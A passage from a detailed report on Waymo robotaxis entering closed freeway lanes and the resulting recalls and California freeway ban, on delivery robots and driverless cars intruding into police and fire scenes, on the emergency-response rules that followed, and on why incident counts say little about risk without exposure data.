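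The November update may have fixed the fault Waymo described, and the later passes may have had other causes, such as wrong answers from remote assistants. In that case the repair worked, but the recall was too narrow to remove the danger. If cars were still moving off because they calculated that they were blocking the bus, the repair failed. NHTSA needs Waymo's logs to tell which happened, and the answer will affect whether it presses for a new or wider recall. The NTSB's final report may take until January 2028, based on Koopman's estimate that such investigations last 12 to 24 months.

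## Waymo robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

NHTSA is still determining whether Waymo's school-bus repair fell short, but the company's repair for closed freeway lanes more clearly did. Waymo finished installing it on 29 June 2026, but that autumn its cars again drove into lanes that road crews had closed. California then barred Waymo's cars from every freeway in the state.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Miami followed in May 2026 and Austin in September, according to CBS News. In some ways a freeway is easier for software than a city street, because it has no crossings and hardly any cyclists or school buses. But when a crew closes a lane, workers may be on foot a few metres from traffic moving at 65 mph.

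### Thirteen cars on three days

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA that the construction zones were pre-planned and that the cars had failed to recognise the signs. On 20 April the company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes, including some to improve how the cars responded to closures.

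On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Riders in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami lost their freeway trips just before a holiday weekend (SFist, 2026).

Elliot Slade and his fiancée were probably in one of the seven cars. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reproduces his 19 May post about the ride. The car was about five minutes into a trip along US 101 when it reached the construction zone, according to *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026). Slade says it first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it while someone shouted "Stop Waymo". CBS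 News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the car eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood, and that Waymo gave Slade three free rides.

Waymo also mentioned "other events" to NHTSA, so there may have been more than thirteen entries. The thirteen known entries happened on three days, which suggests that cars running the same software made the same mistake at the same closures. A quick report from the first car could therefore protect the others. If all seven cars on 18 May came to the same closure, Waymo could have prevented up to six of the entries by blocking that stretch on its map as soon as the first car drove in.

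### Missing the closure or misjudging it

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. For Phoenix, the only cause the company gave was that the software failed to recognise the construction zone. For the Bay Area, it said the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. Waymo hasn't said how many of the seven cars fall under each cause, or what the other hazards were.

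Slade's account fits the second cause. He says lanes were merging and there were cars "all over the place". The software may have treated the merging traffic as the main danger and the lane behind the cones as a safe way out. If it then handled that lane as an ordinary empty one, it would have accelerated to normal freeway speed, as Slade says it did.

The two causes can also work together. Suppose a planner estimates the probability *q* that a lane is closed. It applies a penalty *C* for driving in a closed lane and a penalty *H* for staying near the hazard. It changes lanes if

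*q* × *C* < *H*

The formula and these numbers are invented. Let *C* be 100 and *H* be 40. If the software is 90% sure that the lane is closed, the expected penalty for entering is 90, which is more than *H*, so the car stays where it is. If it is only 30% sure, the expected penalty falls to 30 and the car enters, which is a failure of recognition. If engineers had instead set *C* at 30, the car would enter even if the software were certain that the lane was closed, because the priority is wrong.

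The car in this example enters whenever *q* is below *H*/*C*, or 40%. Doubling *C* to 200 lowers that threshold to 20%, so a higher penalty partly makes up for weak recognition. But if the software doesn't detect the closure, *q* is zero and no penalty will keep the car out. If *C* is very high, the car might avoid an open lane just because it runs beside some cones, and brake hard with fast traffic behind it. The example also leaves out slowing down in the car's own lane, which is often the best response to a hazard ahead.

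A recall that Waymo filed earlier that spring is a clearer case of a car detecting a danger and driving on. On 20 April an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, during extreme weather. The car had already detected the water, so the planner needed to stop it, and better cameras would not have helped. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow for floodwater on faster roads without stopping.

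Waymo applied an interim remedy the same day, but it did not change that response. The company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads likely to flood while it worked on a permanent fix. A month later it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, partly because its cars had driven into flooded areas, as SFist reported. Map restrictions can keep cars away from expected flooding, but a car can still encounter a flood on a street that isn't restricted.

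### Closures on a map and closures on the road

Road authorities know days ahead which ramps they will close for planned work such as resurfacing, and when. If Waymo gets that schedule, it can mark the ramps as closed on its map, and the routing software will send the cars another way, whether or not they would have recognised the signs. This is the same safeguard as a no-go zone on a robot dog's map, and it could have prevented all six entries in Phoenix, provided the schedule was correct and reached Waymo in time.

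The positions of cones are harder to know in advance. A schedule might list the two right-hand lanes as closed between two exits from 10 p.m., but the crew decides on the spot where the row of cones begins. The crew may start late or move the cones forward as the work advances, and a passing truck may knock some over. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains that sudden changes like these make the road differ from the detailed map Waymo prepared beforehand. The car then has to use its cameras and lidar to recognise the moved cones, temporary barriers and workers' signals.

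The software has to treat separate cones as one line that the car mustn't cross, even if one is missing or has rolled into the next lane. Detecting each cone isn't enough, because the road between them is empty. In a hypothetical closure with cones 15 metres apart, each gap is about three car lengths long.

Some closures are unscheduled. On 30 August 2025, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, a burning car started a grass fire that shut Interstate 280 in Woodside, California. Highway patrol officers escorted stranded drivers back to an exit the wrong way along the southbound side. A Waymo with one passenger tried to continue south until an officer steered it to safety, according to The Almanac (2025). The map's direction of travel was temporarily wrong, because the safe and lawful course was to follow an officer against the normal flow of traffic.

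Maps still help when nobody knows a closure's exact edges in advance. Waymo could route its cars off any stretch of freeway with scheduled work, or have them slow down before they reach it. Trips would take longer, but the cars would depend less on recognising every cone at 65 mph.

### What each part of the repair could do

When Waymo first described the June remedy to NHTSA, it promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" without explaining either. An amended report on 2 July listed six changes.

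| Change | Cause it addressed | When it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Failure to recognise the zone | Before entry |
| Construction zones rank higher against other hazards | Wrong priority | Before entry, if the software recognises the zone |
| Operational changes to identify planned zones and reduce entries | Failure to recognise the zone | Before entry, if the closure is on a schedule |
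| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a zone | Neither | After entry |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a zone | Neither | After entry |
| More remote assistance for a car that has entered a zone | Neither | After entry |

The first two changes match the two causes Waymo gave for the Bay Area. The third suits Phoenix, where the work was planned and cars could rely on a map instead of having to recognize the closure. The other three are meant to reduce the danger when cars enter closed lanes anyway.

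Lower speed could make a worker in the lane much safer. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 75 metres to stop from 65 mph, but less than 15 metres from 25 mph. A better response to emergency vehicles might have ended Slade's ride sooner, since a patrol car was chasing the robotaxi.

Remote assistance is less useful at freeway speed, because a car doing 65 mph travels 290 metres in the ten seconds an assistant might take to look at the pictures and answer. The car has to slow down or stop for the help to be of much use. The assistant can also give the wrong answer, as happened on East Oltorf Street in Austin.

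The package's weakness is that most of it depends on the software recognizing construction zones. The higher priority for these zones, the lower speed and the better response to police take effect only once the software detects a possible construction zone. Only the changes for planned closures could work without that detection, and they don't help when a closure is missing from the schedule.

Waymo did not tell NHTSA of any test that the new software had to pass, or how often its cars recognised construction zones before and after the update. Company officials said they had used simulation and testing during the break, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*, but no published results are known.

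### Two dates for the return

Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June 2026, but news outlets date the return to 29 July. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), for instance, quotes a Waymo announcement from that day that freeway routes were coming back, starting in Phoenix.

The dates probably refer to different things. "Operations" can include driving without paying passengers, so the cars may have driven on freeways for almost five weeks before Waymo let the public ride on them again. Waymo hasn't publicly explained the gap. On 25 June it was still installing the update, which reached the last driverless car four days later, so the first cars to return presumably already had it.

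The pause in service lasted about ten weeks for riders. Resuming service doesn't end a recall, though SFist wrote at the end of July that Waymo was "ending the recall". A Waymo spokesperson said at the time that service would follow in the Bay Area and Los Angeles within days.

### Eleven more entries

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eleven times from 1 October 2026, according to a filing that NHTSA published on 24 November (Shepardson, *ウェイモのリコール、通行止め車線への進入11件が理由*, Reuters). Three of the entries happened on 9 November, when cars drove into lanes that a crew had closed with cones. Three days earlier, Waymo had changed the conditions in which its cars could operate to reduce the risk of such entries.

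California's Department of Motor Vehicles also describes an event involving three cars, but gives a different date. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said that the Waymos drove into a construction zone on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The construction zone was an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

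The two accounts may describe separate events. If so, Waymo changed its operating conditions the day after the cars entered the closure on US 101, three more cars entered a closure on 9 November, and at least six of the eleven entries happened within five days. But the DMV mentioned only one construction-zone event in November, so either the 9 November entries took place outside California or one of the dates is wrong. The date matters for judging the repairs, because cars that entered on 5 November had only the June repair, while cars that entered on 9 November also had the new limits.

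Cars still entered closed freeway lanes after the June repair, and it is unclear whether the repair reduced the number of entries. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and there were 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, a similar rate. However, the recalled fleet had grown by about 16%, from 3,871 vehicles to 4,488, and Waymo had added freeways in Austin. It had also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. A fair comparison would need the number of closures the cars encountered in each period, which nobody has published.

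Waymo has not publicly given a detailed cause for the autumn entries. It says only that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed lane and continue driving in it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The continued driving is worrying because three of the June changes were meant to help after a car had entered. If the cars kept going at normal speed, the software probably hadn't detected the construction zone. If they slowed down but did not leave or stop, the software may have detected the zone but responded inadequately. A record of each car's speed after it passed the first cone would help investigators tell these cases apart.

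### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November, a driverless Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280. The officers were holding back the traffic behind them so that debris could be cleared from the road ahead. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers used their vehicles to block the car before it stayed back. It was unclear whether anyone was inside.

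Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video, shot from the front row of traffic, in which the Waymo edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates before one of them swerves into the gap. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says the car sped past stopped traffic, at one point with its turn signal on. These may be different moments of the same approach. The turn signal suggests that the planner was preparing an ordinary lane change around slow vehicles. If so, the software had detected the patrol cars but had not treated them as a barrier.

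The officers were restricting traffic using only their cars. There were no cones, and part of the road was physically clear. A human driver who has never heard of a traffic break would probably still stay behind a row of police cars with their lights on. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a local television station that an automated car can identify everything on the road and still fail to understand the context.

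The June repair probably wouldn't have helped. It improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. For that improvement to apply, the software would have had to mistake the traffic break for roadworks.

The highway patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident. New state rules let emergency officials send a driverless-car company an electronic geofencing order, which marks out an area that its cars must leave or avoid within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Such an order suits a fire or a flooded district better than a traffic break, because a car doing 65 mph covers about 2.2 miles in two minutes and the officers' blockade may be moving too. In a traffic break, the car has to respond to the patrol cars in front of it.

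### California's order

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It found that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers and equipment present. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action for similar incidents in May.

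The legal basis is the DMV permit that a company needs before it may carry passengers without a driver. According to CPUC (2026), the state's utilities regulator, the applicant must specify the operating conditions its cars were designed for and satisfy the DMV that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. A company also needs approval to expand the area where its cars may operate. Under rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, the DMV can impose targeted restrictions on a fleet. Freedom Bunker reports that the November order restricts both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for testing and one for public service.

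The same rules require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. They must also give the DMV details of any incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it is serious enough for priority review, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

The DMV used a targeted restriction to act against the freeway failures without stopping the rest of Waymo's service, which still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. The order doesn't deal with similar trouble on those streets. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* describes one case, in which a Waymo moved into a police scene on 20 November.

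Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and said the same about the 11 entries reported in its federal filing. With the 13 in the spring, that makes 24 known entries. As with the school buses, this is too few to show that the risk is low, and the entries are not independent because several cars drove into the same closure.

Waymo could make a stronger case by citing its overall safety record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than human drivers' rate, though its researchers acknowledged that such comparisons are difficult. If riders who lose their freeway trips switch to human-driven cars, the ban could cause more crashes than it prevents. But the Phoenix figure covers all of Waymo's driving there, and a car that is safer than a human driver on most roads can still endanger a road crew.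 Crash data also exclude most of the problem. Six Waymo cars drove into construction zones in April, but at the time of the June recall, NHTSA's data included four Waymo incidents on or near Phoenix freeways, none of them in a construction zone.

The DMV therefore had good reason not to wait for a collision. It had seen the failure return after a repair, and the people most at risk were workers who had not chosen to ride in a Waymo. Koopman welcomed the order and called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". He also pointed to the commercial cost, since much of the value of freeway driving comes from airport trips. Waymos can still reach San Francisco's airport on surface streets, but more slowly.

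### Waiting for a second repair

Waymo went further than California required by stopping freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets on 11 November, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The public learned of the state's order and the wider pause six days later. Waymo has continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

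On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the company's entire driverless fleet. One recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed the update for it on 6 November. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed.

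As of early December 2026, no known public record shows that California has lifted the order or that Waymo has resumed driverless freeway rides anywhere. Before the DMV considers a return, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The agency has given no timetable. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV will review whatever corrective steps Waymo submits.

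There is no known public standard for how much evidence would be enough. Suppose the DMV wanted to be 95% confident that a Waymo would enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures it came to. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for school buses, the cars would have to pass about 3,000 different closures in a row without entering one. The closures must be different because a hundred cars that pass the same row of cones correctly provide little more evidence than one car. Waymo could collect part of that record with specialists at the wheel, counting it as a failure whenever a specialist had to keep the car out of a closed lane.

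## Delivery robots and driverless cars at police and fire scenes

Road crews close lanes with cones and printed signs that look much the same from site to site, but police officers and firefighters often have to close a street with whatever they have, such as tape, a patrol car parked sideways or a raised arm. These closures aren't on any map and may last only a few minutes. Delivery robots and driverless taxis have driven into such scenes.

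### The robot in Chandler

On 15 June 2026, a SWAT team, a police unit trained for armed confrontations, surrounded a house in Chandler, Arizona, over a possible weapons offence. A DoorDash delivery robot called Dot was on its way to deliver food nearby. Dot is about a tenth of the size of a car and carries cameras, lidar and radar.

*Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*, a police trade site's summary of local television reporting, describes video of the robot heading for the police perimeter. Officers told it to turn round, but it kept going. According to the Romanian newspaper Libertatea, it then stood still while the team set off an explosive at a window and the suspect came out with his hands behind his head. Geo News (2026) reports that DoorDash had nobody at the scene, so police had to contact the company. A technician took the robot away in a truck. No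 injuries involving the robot were reported.

In a statement quoted by the legal writer Moritz, DoorDash said that its robot "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely while the authorities managed the scene. The company also said that it was still investigating, according to La Nación's *¡Salí de ahí!*, so it defended the robot's behaviour before it had finished its investigation.

Police and reporters mostly describe how the robot approached the scene, while DoorDash describes how it waited there. Both accounts can be true if the robot drove on after the officers' orders and stopped later. But DoorDash's statement doesn't explain why the robot approached an armed operation or why it stayed. It is also unclear how far the robot got. Geo News reports that it drove through the scene, while the trade site says both that it entered and that it remained "in the vicinity".

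There is no known public record of what the software detected. DoorDash's *Meet Dot* mentions testing around road closures and emergency vehicles but gives no results. It also says that remote operators can step in when a robot has trouble. It is not publicly known whether an operator was watching in Chandler or tried to back the robot out.

### When stopping is the wrong response

Driverless machines usually stop when they can't safely continue, reaching what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". This makes sense on an ordinary pavement, because a stationary robot won't run into anyone and people can walk round it. At an armed standoff, however, it can block an officer's path or view, and somebody may have to walk into the danger area to fetch it. Dot did roughly the right thing if it stopped short of the perimeter, but if it was already inside, waiting there only prolonged the intrusion.

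A driverless car can do much more harm by moving than by staying still, though. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

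A simple comparison shows when a machine should leave. Let *w* be the risk it adds for each minute it stays, *T* the number of minutes until the emergency ends, and *L* the risk of driving out. Leaving is safer if

*w* × *T* > *L*

If *w* is 1 and *L* is 5, which are invented values, the robot should wait when the emergency will end within five minutes and leave when it will last longer. In the Cruise case, *L* was very large because a person was under the car, so the car should have stayed still.

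A delivery robot has no good way to estimate *T*, but a police officer may have some idea. So a robot inside a police scene should contact a remote operator at once, and the operator should call the police. If the police want the robot to leave, the safest way out is usually the way it came in, since that path was clear a moment earlier.

A bystander's video from Hollywood, posted on 23 April 2026, appears to show two delivery robots stopping for a shorter time beside police officers and paramedics who were helping a man in distress. The robots were apparently run by Serve Robotics. Landymore, in *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident*, reports that one backed out after half a minute. The other stayed less than a foot from the group for about three minutes, until the man left on a stretcher. La Nación also mentions a delivery robot that entered a taped-off crime scene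 in Los Angeles in 2022. No known police account confirms either case, so they are weak evidence. But Serve now has more than 500 robots in Los Angeles, according to the Miami Herald's *Los Angeles neighborhoods see influx of 500 delivery bots*, so there will be many more chances for such encounters.

### Driving round the roadblock

At about 3:40 a.m. on 28 November 2025, Los Angeles police were making a high-risk arrest after chasing a stolen vehicle. A Waymo carrying a passenger drove through the junction where they were working, which KABC's *Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene in downtown LA* (2025) identifies as First Street and Broadway. Police1 reports that officers were holding the suspect at gunpoint.

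Waymo said its car came to a street blocked by police vehicles and turned onto an open street that other traffic was using. The company said the car was near the scene for no more than 15 seconds. The police said officers had not yet blocked traffic when the car drove through and that the car did not affect their tactics, according to *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025).

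According to the police, the car crossed no barrier at the junction. The case is therefore weaker evidence of rule-breaking than the Chandler one, although the video looks alarming. A human driver might have made the same turn, though one who saw officers pointing guns would probably have stopped or turned back.

The car's route suggests a more general problem with software that treats patrol cars as an obstacle. Such software will look for the nearest way round them, which may lead further into the scene. Taking the next street is the right response to a fallen tree, but when police have blocked a street, the next one may be dangerous too, because the patrol cars may mark one edge of a larger area.

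On 5 June 2026, an empty Waymo car entered a police perimeter in Phoenix during a search for an armed suspect. It circled a car park there for several minutes while officers shone torches at it, according to Hoodline's *Waymo Robotaxi Wanders Into Phoenix Police Manhunt Near Sky Harbor* (2026). Waymo said that the car had reached a blocked road and rerouted into the nearby car park.

In another case, a Waymo drove past flares into a fire scene in Hollywood that firefighters had blocked off. Witnesses said it stayed for about ten minutes before making a U-turn, The Western Journal's *Another Self-Driving Car Goes Rogue in California* reports, citing a local television station. Unlike the car at the Los Angeles standoff, this one passed a warning that was already in place.

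### Boundaries with no standard form

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about what NHTSA called "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. According to Stumpf's *'Public Trust Is Earned'*, the letter lists flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones among the things that vehicles failed to recognise. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports that he wanted solutions by the end of July, while Stumpf mentions meetings with developers by the end of the year.

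Detecting these things is only part of the job. The machine also has to work out what they mean.

| Signal | Difficulty in detecting it | What the machine has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Police tape | It is thin, and it sags and twists in the wind | Which side is closed, and where the area ends if the tape doesn't go all the way round |
| Hand gesture | It is brief and varies between officers | Whether the person has authority and is addressing this machine |
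| Shouted order | The machine needs microphones and has to pick out speech over sirens | Who is shouting, at whom, and where they want the machine to go |
| Parked patrol car | Usually little | Whether the car is a barrier or its driver has gone for coffee |

Parked cars are the easiest to detect but perhaps the hardest to interpret, as in the highway patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280. Gestures have also caused problems and led to one of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026.

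People could misuse machines that obeyed everybody. In 2023 activists in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, according to the California State Assembly. A thief could similarly order a delivery robot into an alley. Wrongly obeying an order to go ahead is riskier than wrongly obeying one to turn back, because it may put the robot in front of a gun rather than just delay a delivery. A delivery robot could therefore reasonably turn back for almost anyone, as long as the way back is clear, but require confirmation before it enters a closed area.

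Suppose Dot is 50 metres from the house in Chandler. Its cameras pick up several patrol cars with their lights on, people in helmets crouching behind the cars and a strip of tape. Any one of these could be harmless, but together they make a police operation likely. The software should then infer that the closed area probably extends beyond the road behind the tape and may include the customer's address. The robot should stop well short of the cars, move back if it can and warn other robots to avoid the block.

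A delivery robot should ask a human if the signals conflict or if it can't finish the delivery without going nearer, and it should stay outside while it waits for an answer. The remote assistant should check with the police before letting it through, because a police scene may be even harder to judge from a camera image than the school bus on East Oltorf Street.

### San Francisco's complaints

San Francisco had these problems years before Chandler. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the state utilities commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. The authority cited 911 calls about driverless cars that drove erratically or blocked traffic, and the stops seemed to last from minutes to hours. It thought these were probably a fraction of the cases, because most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice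 a stopped car. The calls don't show how often a stopped car delayed a fire engine.

In August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. It took away Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian that October and the company was accused of misrepresenting the crash.

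Complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials led California to pass a law, AB 1777, in 2024. Its main duties had not yet taken effect when the city had a power cut on 20 December 2025. During the power cut, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Each car may have been right to stop at a dead traffic light, but so many stopped cars could have blocked streets that ambulances needed.

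### What California has required since July

Since 1 July 2026, companies that run driverless cars in California have had to keep an emergency telephone line open whenever their cars are on public roads. Someone who can monitor the cars must answer within 30 seconds, according to the text of the law published by FindLaw. The cars also need a two-way voice link so that an officer standing beside one can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the officer move it, or move it as the officer directs.

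If a car has a manual override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. The override could be the quickest way to move a car that is blocking a fire engine. It is less useful in an armed standoff, because an officer would have to leave cover to reach the car.

Officials issuing an electronic geofencing order can use an address, junction or coordinates to identify the area that cars must leave or avoid, and must state how long the order will initially last. The company then has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet, though the cars don't have to be out of the area by then. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency changed its draft definition of "avoidance area" after commenters objected that it went beyond the law. A company whose cars violate an order may face permit restrictions or suspension.

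An agency may not be able to send these orders on the day it first needs them, because a company has 30 business days to supply the necessary information after the agency says it wants to use them. Police and fire departments should therefore set this up with every operator in their area before an emergency.

These measures take time to work, so the machine has to recognise the scene itself for the first minute or so of an emergency. The Waymo at the Los Angeles standoff left within 15 seconds, before an operator would have had to answer the phone. The city's police already had a round-the-clock hotline to Waymo, but nobody could have used it in time. An order to avoid the area could have kept the car out only if officers had sent it a few minutes earlier. In Phoenix and at the Hollywood fire, the cars stayed for several minutes, so a quick call might have got them out sooner.

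The California State Assembly points out that a notice of noncompliance carries no specified penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do with one.

Another law, SB 1246, adds local penalties from July 2028 for companies whose cars block emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. The fines can reach $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that companies will also have to provide "local incident technicians" who can help at the scene. The 30-minute threshold is generous, since a patient can die in far less time when an ambulance is blocked. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would set national standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

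### Whether the rules cover sidewalk robots

California's duties to answer a police call within 30 seconds and obey an electronic order to leave apply only to manufacturers that operate autonomous vehicles under a DMV testing or deployment permit, so they don't cover operators of robots that don't need one. When the DMV opened its permits to delivery vehicles in 2019, the rules were meant for vans and pickup trucks, not sidewalk robots, according to Streetsblog SF's *DMV to Allow Testing of Autonomous Light-Duty Trucks on CA Roads* (2019).

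Dot is harder to classify because it also drives on roads. In Fremont, California, its planned speed limits are 5 mph on sidewalks, 16 mph in bike lanes and 20 mph on neighbourhood streets. The DMV's 2026 rules include a category for autonomous vehicles that travel below 25 mph, and Dot might fit it. But the City of Fremont's *DoorDash Delivery Robots* mentions only a city permit for using public streets and sidewalks. DoorDash may still have or need a DMV permit, so it is unclear whether the state's emergency duties cover Dot.

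Fremont can revoke its permit at any time over safety problems. Whatever the DMV decides, the city could also require an emergency line answered within 30 seconds and a way for police to move the robot as conditions of the next permit.

California's law would not have applied in Chandler, Arizona, in any case. Eight days after the standoff there, the police department in Paradise Valley, also in Arizona, posted a notice introducing residents to Dot. The department asked them to give the robot space and not to obstruct it, but the notice did not include a number to call if one drove into an emergency.

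## What incidents can and cannot say about risk

Public sources describe one case of a delivery robot at an armed standoff in Chandler, 24 of Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes and about 34 of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. These counts don't show which machine is most likely to break a rule, because Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, some of them past cameras, and nobody publishes how often delivery robots come near a police scene.

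The number of violations on record depends on three things:

recorded violations = *E* × *r* × *d*

*E* is exposure, here the number of encounters in which the machine could have broken the rule, *r* is the chance that it breaks the rule in one encounter, and *d* is the chance that somebody records the violation. Only *r* describes how the machine behaves. Suppose one fleet has 20 recorded violations in 20,000 encounters with stopped school buses and another has five in 1,000. If witnesses record the same share of each fleet's violations, the second fleet breaks the rule five times as often per encounter.

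A count can also rise while the machines improve. If a fleet doubles and *r* falls by a third, the count still goes up by a third. Publicity can raise *d*, as it probably did for complaints about Tesla's FSD after NHTSA opened its red-light investigation.

The measure of exposure has to suit the violation. Miles work well enough for ordinary collisions but not for violations involving school buses, because a robotaxi that drives all night adds miles without encountering any.

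### Who records what

| Source | What it records | What it misses | Who has the exposure data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-bus cameras | Vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out | Vehicles that stopped, and buses without cameras | The district knows how often its buses stop; Waymo knows how often its cars met one |
| Owner complaints | What a driver noticed and chose to report | Errors that the driver corrected and forgot, or never noticed | The carmaker, if it logs miles driven with the software on |
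| Police citations | Violations that an officer or an automatic camera caught | Violations nobody saw, and possibly whether driver assistance was on | The company |
| Company monitoring | Sensor data and software decisions, including near misses | Events that the software misread and no person reviewed | The company |
| Mandatory crash reports | Crashes above set thresholds | Violations without a crash | The company |

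Austin's bus cameras probably give the most complete count of any violation in these cases, because every bus has them and they film human drivers and robotaxis alike. A company's own logs contain far more detail, but if a car doesn't recognise a stop arm, it may also fail to log that it passed one. Waymo could find these unlogged violations by searching its video with newer software, or by comparing its cars' routes with the times and places at which buses stopped.

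Outsiders need the company's data to turn most of these counts into rates.

### What companies have to report

The mandatory crash reports come from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads in which driver assistance or an automated driving system was on at impact or in the 30 seconds before. A company has five days to report such a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed.

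Companies must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated car hit something, or it was the only vehicle involved. This requirement doesn't cover Level 2 cars, such as a Tesla on FSD. If one runs a red light and dents another car, the crash may never appear in the data.

A violation without a crash doesn't appear either. A Waymo can repeatedly pass a loading school bus without triggering a report, as long as it doesn't touch anything or contribute to someone else's crash. NHTSA can still investigate such events, as it did after the Atlanta video.

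In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA answered comments on the order, kept it in its current form, and declined to require reports of fleet mileage or near misses. The agency uses the order to detect defects early, not to compare companies, and it can request mileage when it investigates, as it has with Tesla. This approach is reasonable for finding defects, but for most companies it leaves the public with crash counts and no mileage from which to calculate crash rates.

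The reports also contain errors. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the coded fields of the reports with the companies' written accounts. In at least 237 of the 512 reports that named a police agency in a coded field, the written account didn't mention the police.

Robot dogs fall outside the order, which covers only vehicles made "primarily for use on public roads". Most sidewalk robots probably do too. The status of DoorDash's Dot is less clear because it also uses roads, but the order binds only companies NHTSA has served with it. A delivery machine built for the road can come under the agency's authority. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing an exemption request for Robomart's low-speed driverless delivery vehicle. There is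 no known federal equivalent of the order for sidewalk robots or robot dogs, and it is unclear whether any state has one.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

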